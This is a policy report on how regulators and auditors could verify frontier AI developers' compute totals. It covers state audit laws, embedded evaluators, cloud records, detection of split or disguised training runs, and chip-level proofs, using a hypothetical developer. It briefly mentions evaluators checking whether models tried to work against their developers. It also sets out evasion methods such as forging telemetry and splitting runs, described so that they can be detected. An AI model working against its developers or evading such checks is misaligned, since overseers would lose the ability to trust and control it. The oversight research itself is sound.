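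Finally, the auditor interviews engineers separately, mainly to learn about jobs that are missing from the logs. This works only if staff feel free to answer. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak, which would be a problem for any auditor, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

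An ordinary accounting firm could do most of a revenue audit. It would match contracts and bank receipts to the company's accounts, check how the company records sales through cloud partners, and use an ownership chart to identify affiliates.

Both audits depend on records that the company hands over. If Larkmoor ran a job on chips billed to someone else, its own invoices would not show the job, though the cloud company's might.

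### What Illinois will require

Under Illinois's SB 315, large frontier developers must hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify if that is later. A developer could hire its first auditor as late as December 2028, so some of the first reports may not appear until 2029. A developer that skips the audit faces a fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

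The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The Illinois General Assembly gave auditors access to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of published documents, but it also let developers require on-site reading and forbid notes or copies. Those restrictions are tolerable for reading a policy but would badly hamper a compute audit, because reconciling 113 million chip-hours requires copying figures into a spreadsheet.

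Law firms describe the audit's scope differently. Levi and colleagues write that it covers compliance with the act's obligations, while DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) limits it to the section on frameworks. The statute supports the narrower reading, though that section also contains the rules on transparency reports, summaries of internal use and false statements about catastrophic risk. Incident reports come under a different section, so the auditor does not have to check whether Larkmoor reported every incident.

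Compute is not on the list either, but a thorough auditor would still have to ask about it, because only the compute totals show which models need a transparency report. If Larkmoor had published nothing for its 9 × 10^25 model, the auditor could reasonably request that model's logs. But the act does not clearly stop an auditor from accepting the company's own list of those models. The act also requires no check of revenue, and a developer that wrongly considers itself too small never hires an auditor.

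Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full text. However, the act exempts unredacted copies from public-records requests, so the drafters apparently expected officials to hold some.

Illinois will accept compliance with an equivalent federal regime only if that regime also requires independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The "Great American AI Act", a draft federal bill that DLA Piper describes, would have the government license auditing organisations and require large developers to hire them. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system.

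### California and New York

Earlier versions of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act required audits. SB 53's requirement would have started in 2030, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed its removal first among the concessions to the bill's opponents. The RAISE Act as signed in December 2025 required a yearly independent audit, according to Mondaq, but the amended act does not, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

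On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. Neither requires developers to get an audit. SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to write criteria for state-designated "independent verification organizations". These organizations may charge the companies they assess, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. Each must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and funding, but need not report its findings. Developers have some reason to volunteer, because a court can consider the audit as evidence in a later lawsuit over harm from the model. An earlier version of SB 813 would have set up a state commission to write the standards, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

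From January 2029, AB 1405 requires auditors to join a public register before they sell audits of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Auditors must keep their records for ten years and may not audit their own work. They must also report any important gaps in the access they received. This information would be useful to a regulator, but under the law the report goes only to the audited company. Simply recalculating a compute total may not count as an audit of internal controls, in which case AB 1405 would not apply.

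New York is paying for an evaluator, a centre at Binghamton University that will help the state's new AI office review frameworks. The centre has $55 million in donations and capital, according to The Paypers. Developers will not choose or hire it, but its independence will depend partly on who the donors are. It has no known right to see a company's training records.

### The White House Accord and embedded evaluators

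On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive both sets of findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or set a testing method. The companies will work out standards among themselves.

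Anthropic promised to embed independent evaluators in the company, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Anthropic's evaluators are to have access comparable to an employee's, so that they can watch training and talk to staff. The first is Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and Anthropic pays it directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits, which would fund their own work.

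Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing unnamed sources, reports that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports, although both had publicly promised evaluators editorial independence. By 8 October Anthropic had apparently softened its position. It told Reuters that evaluators it already knew would control their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

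OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, so its work should last until at least mid-March 2027. It will examine, among other things, whether training rewarded models for working against their developers and whether the models have tried to do so inside OpenAI. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

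In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. That seems right about access, because Apollo will see "selected" models and copies saved during training, whereas an evaluator with an employee's access could look for ones that OpenAI had not selected. A compute auditor would also need to be able to look beyond what a company selects.

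| Arrangement | Who chooses and pays | Guaranteed access | What the public gets | Does it cover compute or revenue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Everything reasonably necessary | Summary and redacted report | Compute only indirectly; revenue no |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | The developer, if it wants an audit | None | Information about auditors, not their findings | No |
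| White House Accord | The developer | None specified | No report specified | No |
| Anthropic's evaluators | Anthropic, for Accenture | Comparable to an employee's, with details unsettled | Depends on the evaluator | Not specifically |
| OpenAI's evaluators | OpenAI chose them; who pays is unclear | Selected models and records | Apollo's two reports, with redactions | No; they cover alignment and safeguards |
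| New York's centre | The state, with donors' money | None known | Not yet clear | Not specifically |

### Independence, competence and secrecy

Wherever an audit is available, the developer chooses the auditor. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors chosen and paid by the plants often reported false readings. Illinois forbids audit fees that depend on the result, but Larkmoor could still hire a more lenient auditor the next year.

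Other business with the developer adds to the pressure on an auditor. Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, and a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess, according to Tom's Guide. An auditor in Accenture's position might pass Illinois's test if a court read "financial interest" as ownership. AB 1405's test would be harder to pass because it excludes any business relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair an auditor's independence.

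Illinois could get closer to the Gujarat reform without a new source of money. The state can already charge large developers for the cost of running the act, and the legislature could let it assign auditors and pay them from those charges.

It is also unclear who is qualified to audit AI developers. CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* criticizes Illinois for requiring no licence and having no board to discipline bad auditors. California's register will let people report misconduct, but auditors join by describing their services and methods, without having to pass an exam. Evaluators also doubt how much their tests prove. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to make results meaningful outside the specific settings tested.

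Secrecy is harder to solve because a trade secret can also be evidence of risk. Reuters reports that companies have discussed having their own staff watch embedded evaluators at work, which could make engineers less willing to talk. Apollo is not allowed to publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can disclose that OpenAI refused. A simpler compromise for compute would be for the auditor to give the regulator the itemised total and publish only whether a model is above 10^26 operations, which would reveal very little to competitors.

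### Whether audits should be mandatory

One argument for requiring audits by law is that a company can limit or end a voluntary audit when it becomes awkward. An auditor with the logs could also determine figures that outsiders can estimate only to within a factor of ten or more. The cost looks modest for companies of this size. A $2 million audit, for example, would take 0.4 per cent of the revenue of a developer just above the $500 million line. A mandate could also ease the shortage of auditors, because audit firms will train staff for work they know is coming.

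According to the website anintent, NetChoice, a technology trade group, called the Illinois bill "an impossible compliance burden" because there are no recognised standards or certified auditors for the safety of frontier models. A stronger version of this objection is that a clean report may falsely reassure officials and lead them to stop asking questions if auditors improvise their methods and depend on the developer for next year's contract. Each auditor given access to a company's systems also adds a security risk.

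The objection is strongest against audits that judge whether a model is safe. Illinois's audits mainly check whether a company followed its own rules and whether its internal controls work, which is closer to ordinary auditing. A compute audit would be easier still because it would mostly involve matching logs to invoices. The main obstacle is that the states have not settled which operations count. To catch developers that stay just under the threshold, a state would also have to require compute audits below it, for example from 5 × 10^25 operations.

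## Checking reports against cloud and chip records

Cloud companies keep their own records of who used their chips and for how long, and these may show a training run that is missing from Larkmoor's invoices. Outsiders can also estimate how many chips each large company owns. These sources rarely give an exact training total, but they do not depend on what the developer reports.

### What a cloud company records

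*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) uses privacy policies and interviews with cloud companies to work out what information those companies already collect.

| Kind of record | Examples | Does the cloud company have it? | Can a customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, billing address, card details, internet address | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
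| Groups of machines | Electricity use, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | By changing the job, probably at a cost in speed |
| Single machines | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some companies do | Same |
| Content of the job | Code, data, training settings | No, by design | Not applicable |

A cloud company knows, for example, that a customer had 50,000 chips for 60 days, but not whether the customer trained one model or five. Multiplying each chip's speed by the total chip-hours and an assumed utilisation gives an upper limit, which Heim and colleagues call a compute budget. Larkmoor's project took 113 million chip-hours. At 10^15 operations a second and 35 per cent utilisation, that is 1.4 × 10^26 operations, against the 9 × 10^25 that Larkmoor recorded. A regulator would have good reason to ask about the gap, but it does not prove that Larkmoor misreported, because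 some of those hours went on trial runs that the states may not count.

Estimates of how much computing a given number of chips can do depend heavily on the assumptions. Heim and colleagues estimate that 10^26 operations would take about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation. If each chip's peak speed is 10^15 operations a second, that many chips would perform 1.6 × 10^26 operations in the same time and at the same utilisation, so about 38,000 would be enough for 10^26.

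### Cloud companies as record keepers and verifiers

Heim and colleagues propose that cloud companies protect models from theft, keep records that a regulator could request, verify what their largest customers say, and cut off customers that break the rules. Record keeping requires little more than saving data that the companies already have. To verify a report, the cloud company would ask the customer to declare what a job is for and compare the declaration with its own measurements. If Larkmoor said it had trained several small models, the cloud company could check whether the chips had worked as separate groups or as one. It would refer any conflict to the regulator, and it could refuse to supply chips for a very large run until the developer had notified the government. Heim and colleagues would require this only for the few customers that rent enough chips to train a frontier model.

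One objection is that a cloud company has little reason to report a customer that pays it so much. At $2 a chip-hour, Larkmoor's project would bring in $226 million, far more than any auditor's fee. This pressure probably won't distort billing records, which the cloud company needs for its own accounts, but it is more likely to affect judgements about whether a job looks suspicious.

### American rules on cloud customers

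Executive Order 14110 gave cloud companies a small part of this role. It required companies to report very large computing clusters, and to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer used more than 10^26 operations to train a model. In January 2024 the department proposed rules that would require cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities. Neither the order, since rescinded, nor the proposed rules required cloud companies to report on American customers.

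Recent federal measures aim mainly to stop Chinese companies from renting chips that they are barred from buying. In mid-November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued an interim rule on remote access. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use its chips to give companies from China and certain other countries more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100 chips. At 35 per cent utilisation, 750 chips would take 12 years to perform 10^26 operations, so the limit is low enough to cover any restricted customer that could train a frontier model.

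The rule also requires companies to investigate who owns or controls their customers, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). Those checks could help a regulator discover that two customers belong to the same group, but not how much computing either had used for training.

The rule may face a legal challenge. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, and had supported a bill to extend its authority. The House passed that bill, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reported that the bill had not passed the Senate by mid-November. Another bill, the Cloud Security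 Act, would allow but not require cloud companies to report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

None of these measures would give a state regulator the chip-hours of an American developer.

### Detecting a run that a developer has split up

A developer might split a run into several jobs so that none looks large enough to report. This practice, called compute structuring, resembles splitting cash deposits to stay below a reporting threshold. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) argues that cloud companies could detect compute structuring if five assumptions hold.

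1. Fewer than ten cloud companies can host the training of a frontier model.
2. They can record each job's chips, hours, traffic and chip activity without seeing the customer's code or data.
3. They can verify who their customers are.
4. They can report large jobs, and the customers behind them, to one another or to a central body.
5. A developer wants its model within about 18 months. A method that stretches secret training to three years or more therefore succeeds, because by then the model would be out of date.

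Cloud companies already do much of what the second and third assumptions require. The fourth is still mostly a proposal and would require governments to cooperate if the jobs ran in several countries.

Seferis and Fist consider three scenarios. With sequential jobs, the developer trains for a while, saves the partly trained model and continues in a new job, perhaps with another cloud company. They think this is the easiest, because the engineering hardly changes. With parallel jobs, several accounts train copies of the model at the same time and exchange updates. With disguised jobs, the developer makes training look like something else, such as answering users' questions or forecasting the weather.

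One of the two algorithms in their method sorts individual jobs. If the customer declares a job as training, the algorithm accepts that. Otherwise it compares three measurements with set limits: total operations, operations per second, and traffic between machines. A job over all three limits counts as training, a job over one or two as "potentially training", and a job under all three as something else. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, they suggest a limit of 10^24 on total operations, since a developer might combine many small jobs.

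The other algorithm adds up a customer's jobs over every possible period. It combines consecutive jobs, then simultaneous jobs that exchange more than a set amount of data, and then both kinds together. It flags the customer for inspection if the combined jobs reach the legal threshold, or if their combined speed could train a frontier model within three to four years. Seferis and Fist give no figure for that speed. Reaching 10^26 operations in three years requires about 1.1 × 10^18 operations a second, or roughly 3,000 chips at 35 per cent utilisation.

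Suppose Larkmoor splits a run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations into eleven equal jobs and spreads them over three cloud companies. Each job is ten times the single-job limit, and together they exceed the legal threshold. Larkmoor would fail the speed test even sooner, because its 50,000 chips are about 16 times as fast as the limit allows. To pass that test, it would have to use fewer than 3,000 chips at a time, and the run would take more than three years.

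Disguising a training job does not help a developer much either, because the developer can add fake activity but cannot remove the operations that training needs. That argument is convincing, but the method also flags companies that use several thousand chips only to answer users. Seferis and Fist accept these false alarms because so few customers use that many chips. Their method produces a list of customers to inspect, and inspectors must still find out whether any of those customers trained a model.

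Customer identity looks like the weakest point. The second algorithm starts from one customer's jobs, so if Larkmoor rents chips through three apparently unrelated companies, someone first has to discover that they are connected. The assumption that there are fewer than ten cloud companies is also doubtful, because it covers only those that could host a whole run. A developer that splits its run could also use smaller companies, and there are dozens of those.

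Seferis and Fist identify one case in which the method fails: parallel training with almost no exchange of data. Larkmoor's model has 500 billion parameters, so one full update is about a terabyte at two bytes per parameter. In experiments on models of up to a billion parameters, researchers trained with about 500 times less communication than usual. If Larkmoor's run had 500,000 steps, the same reduction would still leave 1,000 exchanges and about 1,000 terabytes of traffic, which a cloud company should notice. The company would see almost no traffic if the parts could train independently and the developer combined them only at the end. Seferis and Fist note that researchers had tried this only far below frontier scale. If it worked at frontier scale, they think regulators might need proof from the hardware itself. They also warn that the limits will need regular revision, because each year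 developers need only about a third as much compute to reach the same ability.

Seferis and Fist argue from assumptions and did not test either algorithm on real or simulated jobs. They left most of the limits for others to set.

### How accurately software can recognise training

Better recognition of training would reduce false alarms. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that distinguished ten kinds of AI jobs with 95 per cent accuracy. They caution that the researchers behind it had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few types of hardware, and that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high if each error means reporting a customer to a regulator.

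Three studies tested whether software can distinguish training from other work when someone is trying to hide the training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings from the chips' own sensors, such as power, temperature and memory use, in 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a probe clamped around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter that measures a whole building's electricity.

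| Study | Main result | Result for the most difficult disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% accuracy | Detected 43% to 87% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy | Detected 48% to 88%, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Detected at least 96% of undisguised training, with 1% false alarms | Detected as little as 27% in five minutes, but at least 87% over a day |

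The difficult cases for Rahman and Tajdari came from an evader that knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked. Disguises that the classifier had already seen no longer worked. Hiding also slowed training, by 28 to 69 per cent in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests. When Kimpson and colleagues tried the most effective disguise from their simulation on a small model, it needed 93 per cent more compute to reach the same result. If that held for a run of 10^26 operations, it would add about $65 million to Heim and Koessler's cost estimate of $70 million.

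A small error rate can still produce many false alarms when training is rare. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly labelled 3.06 per cent of non-training work as training. If a cloud company had 1,000 large jobs and 20 were training, a classifier with that error rate would wrongly flag about 30 jobs along with the 20 real ones. Their figures come from 30-second samples, so a company that watched each job for days might do better. But they tested machines with at most eight chips, and a frontier run uses tens of thousands.

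Even when a cloud company can recognise training, it may not know how much computation to count towards the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference, the work of running a finished model, may become harder to tell apart as they converge. Reinforcement learning already mixes them. Larkmoor used 1.2 × 10^25 operations to generate attempts at problems, which would look much like answering users. A cloud company that added up only the jobs it recognised as training could leave those operations out and place the model below the threshold.

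### Balancing chips against reported totals

A regulator could also start from a developer's whole stock of chips and subtract every use that the developer reports. Suppose Larkmoor has grown and now controls 300,000 chips. In a year they can perform

300,000 chips × 10^15 operations per second × 31.6 million seconds × 0.35 ≈ 3.3 × 10^27 operations

If Larkmoor's reported training, experiments and service to customers add up to 3.2 × 10^27, the remainder is 10^26, enough to train one undeclared model at the states' threshold. But that remainder is only 3 per cent of the total, which is smaller than modest errors in the inputs.

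| Input | Assumed error | Effect on the yearly total |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 10% either way | 3.3 × 10^26 either way |
| Utilisation | 30% or 40% instead of 35% | 4.7 × 10^26 either way |
| Start date | A third of the chips start a month late | 0.9 × 10^26 lower |

An error of one percentage point in utilisation is enough to hide the run or to make one appear where there was none. If the errors in the chip and utilisation figures are independent, their combined error is about 5.7 × 10^26 operations, so undeclared training would have to be nearly six times the threshold to stand out. Chips that answer users also tend to reach a lower share of their peak speed than chips in training, so the correct average utilisation depends on how the chips are split between the two uses, which is what the regulator is trying to check.

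Public data on chip ownership are at best about this precise. Epoch AI estimates ownership from chip makers' sales, analysts' research and news reports, and gives a range for most of its figures. Chip makers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers, and the chips may not be in use until weeks or months later. Epoch AI also credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so its figures show little about a developer that rents nearly all its chips unless someone adds information from the cloud company's contracts.

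The balance is more useful for ruling out training runs that a company's chips could not have performed. Even at full 16-bit speed all year, 3,000 of these chips would perform only 9.5 × 10^25 operations, so a company that never had more could not have trained a model above 10^26 operations in that year. (For chips that double their speed in 8-bit arithmetic, the limit is 1,500 chips.) The same calculation can expose an exaggeration. If a company with 20,000 chips told investors that it had used 2 × 10^27 operations on a model in six months, the claim would be more than six times what its chips could do at full 16-bit speed.

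Electricity sets a similar limit. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI puts a data centre's total demand at roughly twice that of its chips. A run of 10^26 operations would therefore need about 13 megawatts for a year, or 51 megawatts for 90 days. A site with a 5-megawatt connection could not complete the run within a year on H100s. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so regulators would have to lower these figures regularly.

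The balance can rule out very little when the number of chips is large. Larkmoor's 300,000 chips could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 11 days, and no yearly estimate of capacity would reveal it.

### Developers that own their data centres

Outside records are most useful for checking developers that rent computing power. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI gets most of its computing power from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. Google's and Meta's AI divisions presumably rely mostly on their parent companies' chips, and before SpaceX bought it, xAI owned most of the chips it used.

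Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to a company that supplies its own computing, so it could not avoid them by calling the use internal. But one department would then be vouching for another. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that an owner who controls the software could forge the chips' sensor readings, or replay readings from a permitted job while a hidden one runs.

A probe that belongs to the regulator avoids this problem, but somebody has to install it and protect it from tampering. A single meter for the whole building would be simpler. In a simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, two readings a second were enough to detect the rhythm of training, in which thousands of chips alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results. They have not yet tested the method in a real data centre, where other equipment with a similar rhythm could be mistaken for training.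 The meter can detect that training is happening, but it can't measure how many operations the training takes.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) tests another approach for cases where a regulator can trust neither the chip nor the computer that controls it. The method measures delays in calculation and memory access, which change when a chip is busy, so it could help reveal a chip that is working when its owner says it is idle.

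### Foreign and smuggled chips

A regulator can check reports only against the chips it knows about. A developer might rent from a foreign cloud company that ignores American requests, or use chips smuggled past export controls. Epoch AI estimates smuggled chips in China separately and leaves them out of its main figures. Its ownership data also do not show which country a company's chips are in.

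Billing addresses are a poor guide to where chips are, because a customer with a Singapore address may install its chips elsewhere. NDTV Profit, citing JPMorgan, reports that the share of Nvidia's revenue billed to customers in Singapore rose from 8 to 22 per cent in the years after American export controls began. Nvidia stopped publishing the figure in July 2025.

Investigations are slow. IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* reports that sponsors of a bill to extend the time limit for prosecutions argue that smuggling cases often take more than five years to uncover and prosecute. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, for suspected smuggling before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department did not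 put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies until 23 November 2026.

Two planned measures may improve cloud and chip records. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia will make some overseas cloud companies verify where its chips are. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and electricity use. A regulator could use both figures to check whether a site draws more power than its declared chips need.

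### Commercial secrecy

Chip-hours can reveal a developer's plans. A rival that saw a sudden jump in Larkmoor's use would know that a large new model was on the way, and some cloud companies, including Google, develop competing models. These companies already see their own customers' use, but detecting split runs would also require combining records from several companies. Seferis and Fist suggest replacing customers' names with codes. However, there are so few customers of this size that a competitor could probably guess who was behind a code, so it would be safer to send the records only to a regulator.

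Finer measurements carry a greater risk of exposing confidential information. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and parameters, and even users' text. A regulator could limit this risk by routinely collecting only chip-hours, which cloud companies already need for billing, and asking for more detail only when a developer's chip-hours do not fit its reported total.

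## Technical proofs of what was trained

A bill for 113 million chip-hours does not show which model Larkmoor trained with them. An auditor could find out from the training code and data, but these are among the company's most valuable secrets. Researchers are developing ways for a developer to prove what happened in a training run without handing over the code or data. Some of these methods are nearly usable on small models, but nobody has yet used one to check a frontier run.

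### Re-running a sample of steps

Training consists of many small steps, each using one batch of data. Anyone who has the parameters from before a step, the batch and the settings can repeat that step and compare the result with the original. Larkmoor's main run has 500,000 steps, so a checker would repeat only a few, and Larkmoor must lock its records before it learns which steps will be checked.

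1. Larkmoor saves copies of the partly trained model, called checkpoints, and notes which data it used between them.
2. It calculates a hash of each checkpoint. This is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single digit, and it does not reveal the checkpoint's contents.
3. It combines the fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until only one is left. This structure is a Merkle tree, and Larkmoor sends the last fingerprint to the regulator. If there are 1,024 checkpoints, Larkmoor can later prove that any one of them was in the tree by supplying ten other fingerprints.
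4. The checker picks parts of the run at random. *SciCheck* (2026) suggests using a number that does not exist until after step 3, such as the next block's hash on a public blockchain.
5. Larkmoor hands over the data for those parts only. The checker confirms that they match the fingerprint, repeats the training and compares the end points.

The end points rarely match exactly, because different chips round numbers differently. *SciCheck* therefore compares the gap between them with how far the parameters moved during that part of the run. *OVIG* (2026) compares the directions in which training would next move the parameters from each end point. It also uses the end of each part as the start of the next, so a developer cannot supply the two separately.

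If a fraction f of the steps is false and the checker repeats n of them,

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1 per cent of the steps are false, a checker who repeats 300 chosen at random has a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent, chance of catching at least one false step. If only 0.1 per cent are false, the checker needs to repeat about 3,000 for the same chance. These numbers hardly depend on the length of the run. Repeating 300 of Larkmoor's steps would cost about $38,000 at Heim and Koessler's prices.

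Storage limits make checking more expensive. One copy of Larkmoor's 500 billion parameters takes up a terabyte, so saving a copy at every step would take 500,000 terabytes. Saving one every 100 steps takes 5,000 terabytes, but the checker must then repeat 100 steps at a time. Checking 300 such blocks means repeating 6 per cent of the run, which costs about $3.8 million.

The 95 per cent figure also assumes there are many false steps. Suppose Larkmoor leaves 100,000 consecutive steps out of its record and presents the jump across the gap as one ordinary step. The record then has 400,000 genuine steps and one false one. Repeating 300 steps at random has less than a 0.1 per cent chance of finding the false one, so the checker should also search the checkpoints for unusually large jumps. Larkmoor could disguise the jump as thousands of smaller ones, but random sampling would then probably catch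 some of them. As in an ordinary compute audit, the checker must also trace the run back to random starting numbers.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) avoids most of the storage by checking during the run. Its software signs a record of every update, immediately repeats about 1 per cent of the updates, chosen at random, and then discards the data. It almost always caught undeclared training data in amounts large enough to corrupt a model. It added up to 19 per cent to training time and 11 per cent to memory use. But the largest model had only 2 billion parameters and ran on two chips, and the timing tests covered about 10^18 operations, roughly a hundred-millionth of the American states' threshold. The method also assumes that the developer cannot break the signing software, which is a strong assumption when the software runs on the developer's own machines and the developer has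 hundreds of skilled engineers.

### Signed statements from chips

The chip itself could produce the record as a signed statement, called an attestation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains how this could work. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, and a feature called secure boot that lets the chip start only with approved system software. While Larkmoor trains, that software records which program ran on which data and signs the record with the key. A regulator can check the signature without seeing the program or the data. The chip also counts its signed statements, so Larkmoor cannot delete one unnoticed.

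Some current chips have the necessary features, and the UK AI Security Institute has used them in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic. Certifying a training run on 50,000 chips would be much harder. The proofs are reliable only if the chips' owner cannot extract the key or change the software, and the security record so far is poor. In 2020 a graduate student broke the security of an Intel component that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 weaknesses found in its own and AMD's security features of this type in 2024. Manufacturers usually cannot repair hardware flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million Nvidia H100 chips would cost $120 billion.

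### Measuring network traffic and power

Separate devices avoid the need to trust the developer's chips. A network tap copies some of the data that passes between machines, and an analyst checks whether that traffic fits the training the developer described. Baker and colleagues describe this analysis as an unsolved problem. Copying all the traffic would fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds or less, so taps must record samples or process the data immediately. Tapping the fastest links, which run directly between chips, would require redesigning the hardware around them.

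Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a version that could in principle use parts already on sale. The taps would give the regulator only fingerprints of the traffic, while the developer kept the traffic itself. The regulator could later pick samples at random, and the developer would have to enter them into a sealed computer that reported only whether the samples complied. The system is meant to cost less than 10 per cent of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. The design is still a draft, and nobody has built it. It also needs a procedure for honest faults, since a stray memory error could cause a failed match.

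Power readings take less computation to collect but give less detail. Reading the chip sensors that Rahman and Tajdari used adds no overhead, whereas another method based on a debugging tool adds at least 1,200 per cent to the running time. They checked one desktop computer's power readings against a plug-in meter, but their method still relies on the owner being unable to forge the readings. Power readings can show that chips were training or were busier than the developer claimed, but not which model they trained.

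### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Larkmoor could use one to prove that a training step followed its declared method while keeping the model, the data and the method secret. Earlier systems are far too slow for a whole run. One took about 250 seconds to prove one fine-tuning step for a model with 13 billion parameters, so proving 500,000 steps one after another would take about four years.

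In June 2026 Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed proving only a random sample.

1. Before training, the developer publishes fingerprints of the data, the starting parameters and a description of the method.
2. During training, it publishes fingerprints of intermediate results. A network tap that belongs to the auditor fingerprints the traffic between machines, because otherwise the developer could invent a consistent set of results for a run that never happened.
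3. The auditor picks a step and some of the numbers in it at random.
4. The developer repeats the step and feeds the results into a proof program, which checks that they match the fingerprints and that the arithmetic is right. The auditor receives a short proof and never sees the numbers.

If 1 per cent of the numbers in a result are wrong, checking 4,605 of them misses the error less than once in 10^20 attempts. The proof can also include a running total of operations and fail if that total passes a limit fixed in advance, so Larkmoor could prove that a run stayed below 10^26 operations.

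The proposal does not yet cover reinforcement learning. Larkmoor could correctly prove that its main run took 9 × 10^25 operations, but the proof would omit the reinforcement learning that raised the legal total to 1.08 × 10^26. The design also leaves out mixture-of-experts models and runs spread over several data centres. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect to add all three without a redesign.

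They estimate that the method would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters. Most of this, 1.6 to 8.2 per cent, comes from making the chips produce exactly the same digits every time. That figure is based on a model with 7 billion parameters on eight chips, while the real run behind their example used 16,384 chips. One common way of dividing a model among chips would slow down much more without new software.

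| Method | What it can prove | Extra cost | Largest test | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running steps (Liu and Sharma's version) | The recorded steps lead to this model | Up to 19% more time | 2 billion parameters, two chips | The developer cannot break the signing software |
| Signed statements from chips | Which program ran on which data | Possibly new chips | A pilot of safety tests, not training | The owner cannot extract the key |
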